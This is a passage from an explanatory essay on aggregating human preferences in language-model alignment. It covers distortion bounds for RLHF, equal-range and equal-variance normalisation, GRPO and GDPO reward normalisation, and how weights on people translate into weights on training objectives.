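Those improvements are substantial, even though the simulated preferences didn't exactly satisfy the symmetry condition. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers made people differ more. When people differed most, disagreement with the true average was 18.2% for standard training and 11.2% for the sign estimator. A rival method that sorted people into two types also beat standard training, but it did worse with three or five types.

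The "true" average, however, measures each simulated person's utilities in units of that person's own noise. If a profile led GPT-4o-mini to give more confident predictions, that person's utilities became larger and counted for more. The experiment shows that the method can recover an average of these noise-scaled utilities, but it does not show whether that average measures welfare.

The sign estimator also doesn't fix the scale of the scores, since doubling every score leaves their order unchanged. Aouad and colleagues argue that this hardly matters with linear utilities, because a developer can adjust the KL penalty to suit the scale. That is reasonable for one reward model. But with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, adjusting the KL coefficient β can't set both scales, so someone has to choose how much a point from one model counts relative to a point from the other.

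### How much average utility comparisons can recover

If the probability of a choice rose linearly with the utility gap, pooling would do no harm, because the average of everyone's probabilities would give the average gap. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so a strong preference and a very strong one produce nearly the same choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for any nonlinear curve, two populations can choose in the same proportions and still have different average utilities, even when there are only two responses.

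Gölz and colleagues measure how much this can cost. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise. Let g = 1/τ, which is the reward gap between a response with a utility of 1 and a response with a utility of 0. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

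(g/2) · (1 + e^−g) / (1 − e^−g)

when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.08 at g = 1, 1.7 at g = 3, 2.5 at g = 5 and 5.0 at g = 10.

The proof constructs a population in which every comparison splits about 50/50. For example, suppose g is 5 and about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. When a random person compares the special response with another, the minority almost always picks the special one and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, so it wins about half the time overall. Everyone is indifferent between any two ordinary responses. The special response has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the data identifies it. With many responses, a guess will almost always miss it, and users then get only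 about 40% of the utility they could have had.

The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, because some of the noise in their choices shows how strong their preferences are. A person with a weak preference will sometimes choose the option they like less. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) observe in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that once choices become deterministic, they no longer reveal how strong a preference is.

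Nash learning from human feedback matches the bound. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a model whose responses win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted model. Standard RLHF can do worse. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion without a KL penalty is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at g = 5. They also give examples in which the distortion grows exponentially with g when the KL divergence is limited. In one, annotators mostly compare two responses with a third that the starting model almost never produces. The fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with the third response but inaccurate for comparisons between the other two, and training can realistically choose only between those two.

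In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model produces. They study a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. When the two distributions of responses match, its distortion grows only in proportion to g, as the best possible bound does, though with a larger constant. In a typical setting with a mismatch, the distortion also increases with the size of the mismatch, but they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the later one is better read as a refinement than as a rebuttal. Its results suggest that ordinary RLHF can be a reasonable way to serve the average user if developers collect comparisons of their own model's responses, although the basic limit on what comparisons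 can reveal remains.

The loss can also be much smaller when people want similar things. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that uses information about users to give different groups different responses. Each group has the same worst-case bound, but distortion approaches 1 if almost all its members share a favourite response that the model is free to give, because when people agree, the best response doesn't depend on how strongly each of them feels. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring distortion with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gave everyone the same distribution over coffees.

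All these bounds assume that everyone's utilities have the same limits and that everyone has the same noise, so a point of reward means the same for Ann as for Ben. Any error in this interpersonal comparison would add to the losses.

Asking each person more questions solves only part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. They also mention response times, which may indicate how strong a preference is, although a quick choice could equally mean that the question was easy. With enough comparisons from Ben alone, a developer could recover his utilities, but only in units of Ben's own noise. To add them to Ann's, the developer would need a way to find out whether τ is the same for both people, or a reason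 to count both people as if it were.

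## Normalisation as a choice about whose preferences count

A developer who can't find out whether a point means the same for Ann as for Ben can still adopt a rule for adding their scores. Normalisation rules rescale each person's scores until some statistic is equal for everyone. The most common choice is the range, which gives each person i the weight

a_i = 1 / (max u_i − min u_i)

The main alternative is the variance, which gives the weight

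a_i = 1 / σ_i

where σ_i, the standard deviation, is the square root of the variance of person i's utilities over the options. Under either rule, multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 divides his weight by 10, so the scale he started with makes no difference. But each rule builds in an interpersonal comparison. Equal range assumes that moving from the worst option to the best is worth the same to everyone, and equal variance assumes the same about a typical difference between options.

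### Equal range

Scaling everyone's utilities to an equal range gives relative utilitarianism, which Karni and Weymark derive by adding one axiom, impartiality, to Harsanyi's premises. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. Suppose Ann likes gamble p as much as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, and likes gamble q as much as a 40% chance of her best and a 60% chance of her worst. Her preference for p over q then has a strength of 0.3. If Ben prefers q to p with a strength of 0.3 and everyone else is indifferent, the impartiality axiom requires the observer to be indifferent between p and q.

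Harsanyi's theorem already makes the observer's ranking a weighted sum. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the indifference therefore means that

0.3a_1 − 0.3a_2 = 0

so Ann and Ben have equal weights. The same argument works for every other pair of people.

The proof is short because most of the result follows from how strength is defined. Karni and Weymark ask why an observer shouldn't take the square root of this number for one person and the cube of it for another. They answer that a difference in probability is a natural measure, that it makes gambles easy to evaluate, and that two equally strong claims stay equally strong when we mix the two gambles. They admit that all three answers are contentious, and in the end they rest the comparison on an ethical judgement, as the economist Lionel Robbins had done in 1938. They don't claim that their axioms give a compelling reason to use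 the rule for collective decisions.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule starting from Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets a short list of plausible conditions on group rankings. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the group ranking respond to the strength of people's preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the revised conditions.

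They open with a quotation that explains why independence must be dropped. Knowing only that Ann prefers X to Y doesn't tell us how strongly she prefers it. We find out by comparing X and Y with other options, for example by seeing that the gap between them covers most of the distance from her best option to her worst. A measure of strength based on preferences alone must therefore let third options affect the result.

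### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, concentrate on a similar problem about moral theories. Someone unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a rival theory may want to give weight to both, but each theory has its own scale for the value of actions. They want a rule that gives every theory "equal say", and they think their arguments are relevant to people too.

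They quote two objections to equal range. Sen observed in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all options sum to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance between the mean and the maximum instead.

A simple statistical argument links variance to equal say. If people's utilities are uncorrelated across the options, the variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances, so people with equal variances contribute equally to the differences between options in the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a more formal argument, using two definitions of equal say. Under the first, reasonable assumptions can lead to equal variance, equal range or a rule based on the average distance from the median. Under the second, they can lead to equal variance or a rule based on the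 average gap between two options. Only equal variance follows from both definitions, so they tentatively prefer it. One of their collaborators is less confident, writing in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled rule in a certain sense failed.

### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose there are four options. Ann's utilities for them are (1, 0.05, 0, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1, 1, 0). Both run from 0 to 1, so the equal-range rule adds them unchanged. Ann's standard deviation is about 0.43 and Ben's is 0.5, so the equal-variance rule multiplies Ann's utilities by about 2.35 and Ben's by 2 before adding them. The table gives the totals under these two rules and the two that Sen and Sepielli mentioned. The fourth option always gets 0.

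| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Option 2 |
| Equal variance | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.00 | Option 1 |
| Utilities add up to 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Option 1 |
| Equal distance from mean to maximum | 1.36 | 2.07 | 2.00 | Option 2 |

Ann gets her way under equal variance because she cares almost entirely about one option. Someone who values one option at 1 and the rest at 0 has a smaller variance than someone who values half of them at 1, so the rule scales up the first person's preferences more. With a hundred options, the gap between best and worst would count about five times as much for the person with a single favourite. The same happens for someone who is content with 99 options and would find the last one terrible. Many people would welcome extra protection against a disaster, but giving extra influence to someone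 who is just difficult to please is harder to justify.

Equal variance also depends on how we count the options. If we add a fifth option identical to the first, Ann's standard deviation rises to 0.482 and Ben's falls slightly to 0.490. Option 2 now wins by 2.14 to 2.07. Duplicates don't affect equal range, which is an advantage when the options are a language model's responses, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Under equal variance, someone has to decide whether those phrasings count as one option or several.

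### When the set of options changes

Equal range has its own problem with new options. Karni and Weymark describe the case where a new option is best for one person and leaves everyone else's best and worst unchanged. Suppose Ann values X, Y and Z at 10, 2 and 0, and Ben values them at 4, 10 and 0. After rescaling, X has a total of 1.4 and Y has 1.2, so the group chooses X. Then a fourth option, V, becomes available, which Ann values at 40 and Ben at 0. Ann's rescaled utility for X drops from 1 to 0.25, and the totals become 0.65 for X, 1.05 for Y and 1 for V, so the group now chooses Y.

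The group now chooses Y, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y and the group doesn't choose V. Ann loses X because something she would like much more became possible. Karni and Weymark call such reversals arguably unsatisfactory and note that the Borda count has the same weakness.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a better statistic can't fix this, because every normalisation that respects the Pareto condition either depends on irrelevant alternatives or is a dictatorship. Any such rule that isn't a dictatorship can also be manipulated by lying. With the original three options, Ben could get Y by claiming that X is worth nothing to him, which would lower the total for X to 1.

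A developer can limit the damage by choosing carefully which options go into the statistic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow rules, which normalise separately for each decision, from broad rules, which normalise once over all the decisions that might arise. They prefer a broad rule that weights each possible set of options by the prior probability of facing it. One reason is that narrow rules lead to cycles, recommending A over B, B over C and C over A.

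When each decision has two options, everyone who isn't indifferent ranks one above the other. Normalising to equal range or equal variance makes the gap between the two options the same size for all of them, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Majority votes can produce cycles, as the pooled comparisons do in Dong and colleagues' example.

### People with little at stake

Normalisation also enlarges small preferences. If Ann hardly cares which of today's options the group picks and Ben cares a great deal, a narrow rule gives them gaps of the same size. (Swing weights, by contrast, shrink when little is at stake.) A broad rule handles this case better because it keeps Ann's utilities for today's options in proportion to her utilities for everything else.

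A broad rule still can't adjust for someone who has little at stake in any decision. Suppose Ann would be fairly comfortable in every possible outcome, while some outcomes would leave Ben in agony. After rescaling, the move from worst to best counts as much for her as for him. Karni and Weymark accept this consequence. They think it implausible that utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 would match the objective facts about how much welfare each person gains, if there are such facts. But they doubt that a rule based on those facts would be more appealing, since it would give more to people with a greater capacity for welfare.

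An advantage of equal range is that nobody can dominate the group by claiming to feel everything a thousand times more intensely than others. However, the rule achieves this by ignoring how intensely people feel, even in cases like Ben's where the difference is obvious. A utilitarian who wants to increase total welfare has good reason to reject it in those cases.

### GRPO and GDPO

Developers also normalise rewards when they train language models, mostly for reasons unrelated to fairness. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model produces a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm adds up the rewards for each one. If R_j is the weighted total Σ_k w_k r_k for response j, the response's advantage is

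A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the totals in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely.

Dividing by std(R) scales all the advantages for a prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the rewards trade off against one another, and a reward with a larger scale keeps its larger influence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to use external software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the tool calls from −3 to 3, and another gave 1 for the right format and 0 for the wrong one. With equal weights, one point of correctness, a sixth of its range, fully makes up for failing the format check. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) give an example with three rewards in which the variance of the largest is about 91% of the variance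 of the total.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects comparisons between prompts because it makes the advantages equally large whether the rewards for a prompt's responses differ by a hundredth of a point or by several points. If each prompt came from a different user, GRPO would be a narrow equal-variance rule for users, because each user would have the same influence on training as long as the rewards for their prompt's sampled responses differed at all. Liu and colleagues report that two later systems, Dr.GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division to reduce a bias related to question difficulty.

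Their own objection to GRPO is that it loses information. Suppose one of two responses fails two pass-or-fail checks. Whether the other response passes one check or both, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Their alternative, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), standardises each reward within the group before adding:

A_jk = (r_k(x, y_j) − mean_k(x)) / σ_k(x)

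Here mean_k(x) and σ_k(x) are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over the responses to prompt x. The sum for response j is Σ_k w_k A_jk. A response that passes both checks now gets 1.41, and a response that passes one gets 0.71. A last step rescales these sums across a whole batch of prompts so that the updates don't grow as developers add rewards.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, GDPO maximises a weighted sum in which w_k / σ_k(x) replaces w_k. This is the equal-variance rule in its narrow form, with the sampled responses as the options. If Ann's and Ben's utilities over the four options were two rewards for four responses to a prompt, GRPO would give the highest advantage to the second response and GDPO would give it to the first.

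The effect is small for pass-or-fail rewards in small groups. With four responses, σ_k(x) is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four get the same score. With 16 responses, it is 0.25 if only one passes and 0.52 if half do, so a pass counts about twice as much in the first case as in the second.

Continuous scores can produce much larger differences. In *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to continuous scores for accuracy, coverage and language. They say that the weights control the "relative importance" of each reward, and report better results than with GRPO. But the effective weights differ from image to image, and a reward gets a large one when the sampled captions barely differ on it. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that GDPO trained partly on noise for this reason, by enlarging tiny differences in a length score.

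In NVIDIA's experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average accuracy on tool calls of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On average, it formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues kept GRPO but left out the division, the model never learned the format and got 0% of its responses in the correct format.

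They also trained models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition, a small DeepSeek model trained with GDPO got 29.4% right and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of its answers. With GRPO, it got 23.1% right and exceeded the limit in 10.8%. Before this training, it had got 29.8% right but exceeded the limit in 91.5%. With larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate in several comparisons.

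Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes. The methods' average scores were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on new prompts with three rewards, but not with two or four.

### Weights that fail to set priorities

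Liu and colleagues found that the weights often don't work as intended, even when every reward has the same spread. They tried to make a model with 7 billion parameters prioritise correctness over brevity by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't reliably increase it. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

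Their explanation is that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness. In the runs with the small model, the length score was almost perfect after about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. A weight determines how much a gain counts but not how easily the model can achieve it. If the model can easily shorten its answers, training will produce short ones at any moderate weight. GDPO may strengthen the push towards brevity, because as long answers become rare, σ_k(x) for the length reward shrinks and the effective weight w_k / σ_k(x) rises.

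To fix this, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight on length became a useful control only after the researchers had built the priority on correctness into the reward itself. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of long answers.

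This makes sense for objectives because a short wrong answer is of little use. Applied to people, it would put one person strictly ahead of another. If Ben's utility counted only when Ann's had reached some threshold, a response that Ben hated would be as good as one he loved whenever both failed Ann, which strong Pareto forbids. The experiment also suggests that weight can be a poor measure of a group's influence, because a group whose wishes are hard for a model to learn could have twice the weight of another group and still get much less of what it wants.

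### Correlated rewards

The statistical case for equal variance assumed that people's utilities are uncorrelated. Rewards often aren't. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, for example, so rewards for compiling and for passing tests tend to rise together. Olaleye and colleagues point out that whatever two rewards have in common enters the sum twice. Their method, WAS-PO, "whitens" the standardised rewards, which means converting them into uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one of the original rewards. It then applies the weights to the components. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards, this is the same as replacing the list of weights w with

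Σ^(−1/2) w

Some of the new weights can be negative. With two rewards and w_1 > w_2 > 0, the second weight becomes negative when the correlation is higher than 2w_1w_2 / (w_1² + w_2²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a maths experiment with these weights, the format reward was almost a copy of the correctness reward. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while correctness continued to improve.

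WAS-PO raised the weighted training reward for tool calling by 3.8% over GDPO with three rewards and by 3.9% with four. Accuracy on new prompts didn't improve, and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers don't recommend the method for improving accuracy. They note that correlation needs no correction if the weights apply to the original rewards rather than to the uncorrelated components.

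Whitening would be a mistake if the rewards stood for people. It corrects for the double counting that occurs when two reward models measure nearly the same quality, but adding the rewards of two people who want nearly the same thing counts each person only once. If a hundred people with equal weights agreed almost perfectly, whitening would leave them with only about ten times the combined influence of one person whose views are unrelated to theirs. If Ann had a weight of 1, Ben had a weight of 0.3 and they agreed almost completely, training on the whitened rewards would work against Ben.

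Hu and colleagues use the correlations differently. CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's weighted total and replaces only the number it divides by:

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / √(Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl)

Here ρ_kl is the correlation between rewards k and l within the group. The rewards trade off against one another exactly as they do in GRPO, and the updates are smaller when the rewards agree. Unlike std(R), the new divisor doesn't grow with the differences between responses, so a prompt with larger differences has more effect on training.

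In the coding experiments, CorrGRPO had a higher average score than GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes, without equalising the rewards. Its lead over GRPO was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. At least in these tasks, then, a developer can get much of the benefit of normalisation by controlling the size of the updates, without changing how much each reward counts relative to the others.

### If each reward belonged to a person

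Suppose Ann and Ben each have their own reward model, and a prompt has two possible responses. Ann's scores are 0 and 0.02, and Ben's are 3 and 0. With equal weights, the raw totals are 3 and 0.02, so the first response wins easily. GDPO standardises Ann's scores to −0.71 and 0.71 and Ben's to 0.71 and −0.71. Both totals are then 0, so the responses tie. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, Ann would pick the second response only 50.5% of the time, while Ben would pick the first about 95%.

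A tie might be defensible if we had no idea how Ann's points compare with Ben's, since the unit depends on how consistently each of them chooses. But Ann's scores for different prompts all come from one reward model, so we can compare them with each other without comparing her with anybody else. If her gap is 0.02 on this prompt and 3 on another, and she judges both with equal care, she cares more about the other one. Normalising each prompt separately discards that difference.

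Losing it can make everyone worse off. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have equal weights, and there are three prompts, each with two possible responses, X and Y. On the first prompt, X scores 3 for Ann and 0 for the others, while Y scores 0 for Ann and 0.02 for each of the others. The second and third prompts follow the same pattern, with Ben and then Cat in Ann's place.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
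| Total score if the model always gives X | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total score if the model always gives Y | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All three people would much rather have X on every prompt than Y on every prompt. But after standardisation, two people favour Y and one favours X on each prompt, all by the same amount, so training favours Y on all three. Changing the weights can't fix this, because X wins on a prompt only if the person who wants it has more weight than the other two combined, and only one person can have that much weight. Harsanyi's sum avoids this outcome with any positive weights, because it keeps each person's scores on one scale across all the prompts.

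A developer who wanted to give people equal say could therefore use a broad rule, measuring how much each person's scores vary within a prompt, averaging this over a large set of prompts, and keeping the resulting a_i fixed during training. The variation has to be measured within prompts because the zero of a Bradley–Terry score can differ between prompts. In the example, everyone would get the same weight, and X would win on all three prompts.

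None of this counts against GDPO as a method for training on correctness and format, because no one is treated unfairly when the algorithm enlarges one of those rewards and shrinks the other. Its designers wanted to preserve distinctions between responses and keep training stable, and they judged it by accuracy, formatting, length and bugs. Both aims are good reasons to normalise, and they apply equally when a reward comes from a program that checks whether code runs, but they don't support a claim that a model treats people fairly.

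That claim needs an argument for the chosen statistic and for the prompts used to measure it. Suppose Ann cares only about medical answers, and the developer measures the spread of everyone's scores on a set of prompts that is mostly requests for poems. Her scores will hardly vary on most of the set, so scaling everyone to equal variance will give her a large weight, and her medical preferences will count for more than if the set had included more medical questions.

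## Converting weights on people into weights on objectives

A training run whose reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness needs a weight for each objective, so a developer who has chosen weights for people can't use them directly. Simple arithmetic converts them into weights on objectives, provided the developer knows how much each group of people cares about each objective.

### From people to objectives

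Suppose each group's utility is a mixture of the objectives:

u_i = Σ_k B_ik r_k

Xiong and Singh use this model as the simplest case of their own. They treat each r_k as the same for everybody and let only the coefficients B_ik differ between groups. If we put the mixture into the utilitarian sum and collect the terms for each reward model, we get

Σ_i a_i u_i = Σ_i a_i Σ_k B_ik r_k = Σ_k (Σ_i a_i B_ik) r_k

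so the objective weights are

w_k = Σ_i a_i B_ik

When the person weights sum to one, each w_k is a weighted average of how much the groups care about objective k.

Suppose nurses, students and parents use a medical chatbot. Their coefficients on helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.8, 0.2) for nurses, (0.6, 0.4) for students and (0.2, 0.8) for parents. With equal person weights, the objective weights w are about (0.53, 0.47). If nurses count twice as much as each of the other groups, the person weights are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and w is (0.6, 0.4), a shift of only about 0.07 in each objective weight.

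*Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) contains a very simple version of this conversion. Every five seconds, a traffic light controller polls the drivers approaching a junction about which objective it should pursue, such as minimising everybody's waiting time. Under its proportional rule, each objective's weight is its share of the votes. If seven of ten drivers vote for shorter waits, w is (0.7, 0.3). This amounts to giving each driver a coefficient of 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, and weighting all drivers equally. The objective weights change as cars come and go, even if no driver changes their mind.

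### From objectives back to people

Someone who knows w and B might want to work out whose interests a model serves. The formula then gives one equation for each objective, with the person weights as the unknowns. The equations have at most one solution if no group's row of coefficients is a combination of the other rows. That is impossible when there are more groups than objectives, as here:

| Nurses | Students | Parents | Objective weights |
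|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (0.53, 0.47) |
| 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | (0.53, 0.47) |
| 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | (0.53, 0.47) |

A model with weights of (0.6, 0.4) could reflect the students alone, or a compromise between nurses and parents that gives the students no weight. This is because the students' utility is two thirds of the nurses' plus one third of the parents', much as Cat's was halfway between Ann's and Ben's.

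We can still rule out some weights on people. If w is (0.53, 0.47), the nurses' weight could be anything from 0 to 5/9 and the students' anything from 0 to 5/6. But the parents' weight must be between 1/6 and 4/9, because without them helpfulness would get a weight of at least 0.6. For an assistant with three reward models and millions of users, far more combinations of weights on people are possible.

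Different person weights that produce the same w can produce different objective weights once preferences change. Suppose parents become less cautious and their coefficients move to (0.5, 0.5). A developer who gave students all the weight keeps w at (0.6, 0.4), while one who gave nurses 2/3 and parents 1/3 moves w to (0.7, 0.3). Person weights determine how w responds to changes in what people want, and they can't be inferred from one set of objective weights.

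### When an even balance is bad for everyone

Now suppose that only nurses and students use the chatbot, and the developer chooses w = (0.5, 0.5) because an even balance seems neutral. To find the person weights, we solve

0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2 = 0.5

0.2a_1 + 0.4a_2 = 0.5

The only solution is a_1 = −0.5 for nurses and a_2 = 1.5 for students. Finding a solution is not evidence of fair treatment, because some combination of people's utilities can represent any VNM ranking if their preferences are diverse enough, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains in its proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Fair treatment depends on the weights being positive, and here the nurses' weight is negative, so their gains count as losses.

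A negative weight also explains the earlier case in which Ann and Ben both preferred one response but the developer's objective weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gave the other a higher score. Ann's coefficients are (0.6, 0.4) and Ben's are (0.5, 0.5), so those objective weights are equivalent to weights of −4 on Ann and 5 on Ben.

We can prove that neither nurses nor students lose if the developer moves from an even balance to w = (0.6, 0.4), whatever responses are available. Leave the KL penalty aside for the moment, and assume that training finds the best available model for each set of weights. Let d_1 and d_2 be the changes in the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores when the new model replaces the old one. The new weights are the students' own coefficients, so no available model is better for students:

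0.6d_1 + 0.4d_2 ≥ 0

The old model was the best one for an even balance, so the change can't improve the evenly weighted sum:

0.5d_1 + 0.5d_2 ≤ 0

Three times the left side of the first inequality minus twice the left side of the second gives

0.8d_1 + 0.2d_2 ≥ 0

which is the change in the nurses' utility. Neither group loses, and if each set of weights has a single best model and the two models differ, both groups gain. The even balance therefore can fail the Pareto condition over people, although it looks fair to the objectives.

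With these two groups, the weight on helpfulness must be between 0.6 and 0.8 for both person weights to be non-negative. At exactly 0.6 the nurses have a weight of zero, so Strong Pareto requires a weight strictly between the two values. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves the general result that a group ranking meets the Pareto condition exactly when some set of positive person weights produces it. Equal weights on nurses and students give objective weights of (0.7, 0.3). Moving there from (0.5, 0.5) can't hurt nurses but could hurt students, since it may take the model past the balance students like best.

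For more objectives and groups, *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses Farkas' lemma to show that either w is a non-negative combination of the groups' rows, or some change in the scores hurts no group but lowers the sum weighted by w. For w = (0.5, 0.5), one such change raises helpfulness by 1 and lowers harmlessness by 1.5. Nurses gain 0.5 and students are unaffected, but the weighted sum falls by 0.25. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a language model can make this change, so bad objective weights may do no damage on some prompts.

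An even balance, (0.5, 0.5), can be acceptable, depending on who the users are. If parents also use the chatbot, it corresponds to weights of one half each on nurses and parents, or to positive weights on all three groups.

Xiong and Singh subtract the KL penalty from each objective's average score, and the proof works without changes for scores defined this way. It can fail for the raw scores. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 for both. The starting model produces them equally often, and β is 1. With weights of 0.5 on each objective, the better response leads by 2 points and the trained model produces it 88% of the time. With 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, it leads by 1.8 points and appears 86% of the time. Both groups lose a little from the change in weights because the new model stays closer to its starting behaviour.

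### The comparison inside B

The proportions within a row of B are facts about the groups, but the overall size of a row is not. A nurse would give up four points of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness. A nurse whose coefficients were (8, 2) instead would make the same trade and rank every response the same way. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about any set of linear weights, and treats their total size as a convention.

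The size of a row affects the result of the conversion formula. If we double the parents' coefficients to (0.4, 1.6) and keep the person weights equal, w is proportional to (1.8, 2.2), or (0.45, 0.55) when scaled to sum to one. Harmlessness now has more weight than helpfulness, even though every group ranks the responses as before. Doubling a row has the same effect as doubling that group's person weight.

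Several personalisation methods fix the size by requiring each person's coefficients to be non-negative and sum to one. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of reward functions from many users' comparisons and describes each user by coefficients on those functions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use the same constraint in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* and interpret the coefficients as "relative importance". Fixing the size this way involves no comparison between people as long as each user gets a separate model.

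Making each person's row of coefficients sum to one becomes an interpersonal comparison when a developer uses the coefficients to tune a shared model. If the objectives are fixed, a response that scores one point higher on every objective is then treated as worth exactly one unit to everybody. The proportions within each row don't support that assumption. A parent worried about a child's overdose may gain far more from the better response than a student finishing an essay.

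The work on heart transplants sometimes scales each person's coefficients so that their squares sum to one, rather than the coefficients themselves. This leaves each person's ranking unchanged, but it can change how much influence they have on a shared model. Suppose Ann cares about only one objective and Ben cares equally about four. Ann's coefficient is 1 under both conventions, but each of Ben's is 0.25 when the coefficients sum to one and 0.5 when their squares do. The second convention therefore doubles Ben's influence. Like the range and variance rules, each convention needs to be justified as a way of comparing people.

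The constraint can also discard evidence. To estimate B, Xiong and Singh propose showing groups two responses and asking which objective differs most between them. In their model, the odds of naming an objective grow exponentially with its coefficient times the gap in its scores. If both scores differ by one point, a group with coefficients (0.8, 0.2) names the first objective about 65% of the time. A group that named it 90% of the time would need coefficients about 2.2 apart, but the constraint that they be non-negative and sum to one keeps them within 1 of each other. The fit would therefore give this group (1, 0), the same as a group that named the objective 73% of the time, and lose the extra consistency, whatever its cause.

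Requiring non-negative coefficients causes a separate problem when people want opposite things. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, where one person would rather sacrifice pedestrians than passengers and another prefers the reverse. Their coefficients on the same feature have opposite signs, and relabelling the feature can't make both positive. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows coefficients of either sign, so one objective can serve both users who like long answers and those who like short ones.

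Another solution is to list both length and brevity as objectives. Someone with coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) is then indifferent to length, while someone with (0.9, 0.1) prefers long answers with a net strength of 0.8. The constraint then limits how strong a preference can be without making everyone's preferences equally strong.

### Objectives learned from data

So far the objectives have had names. When a program learns them from people's choices, it has some freedom in deciding what to count as an objective. For instance, we could replace helpfulness and harmlessness with their sum and their difference:

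q_1 = r_1 + r_2 and q_2 = r_1 − r_2

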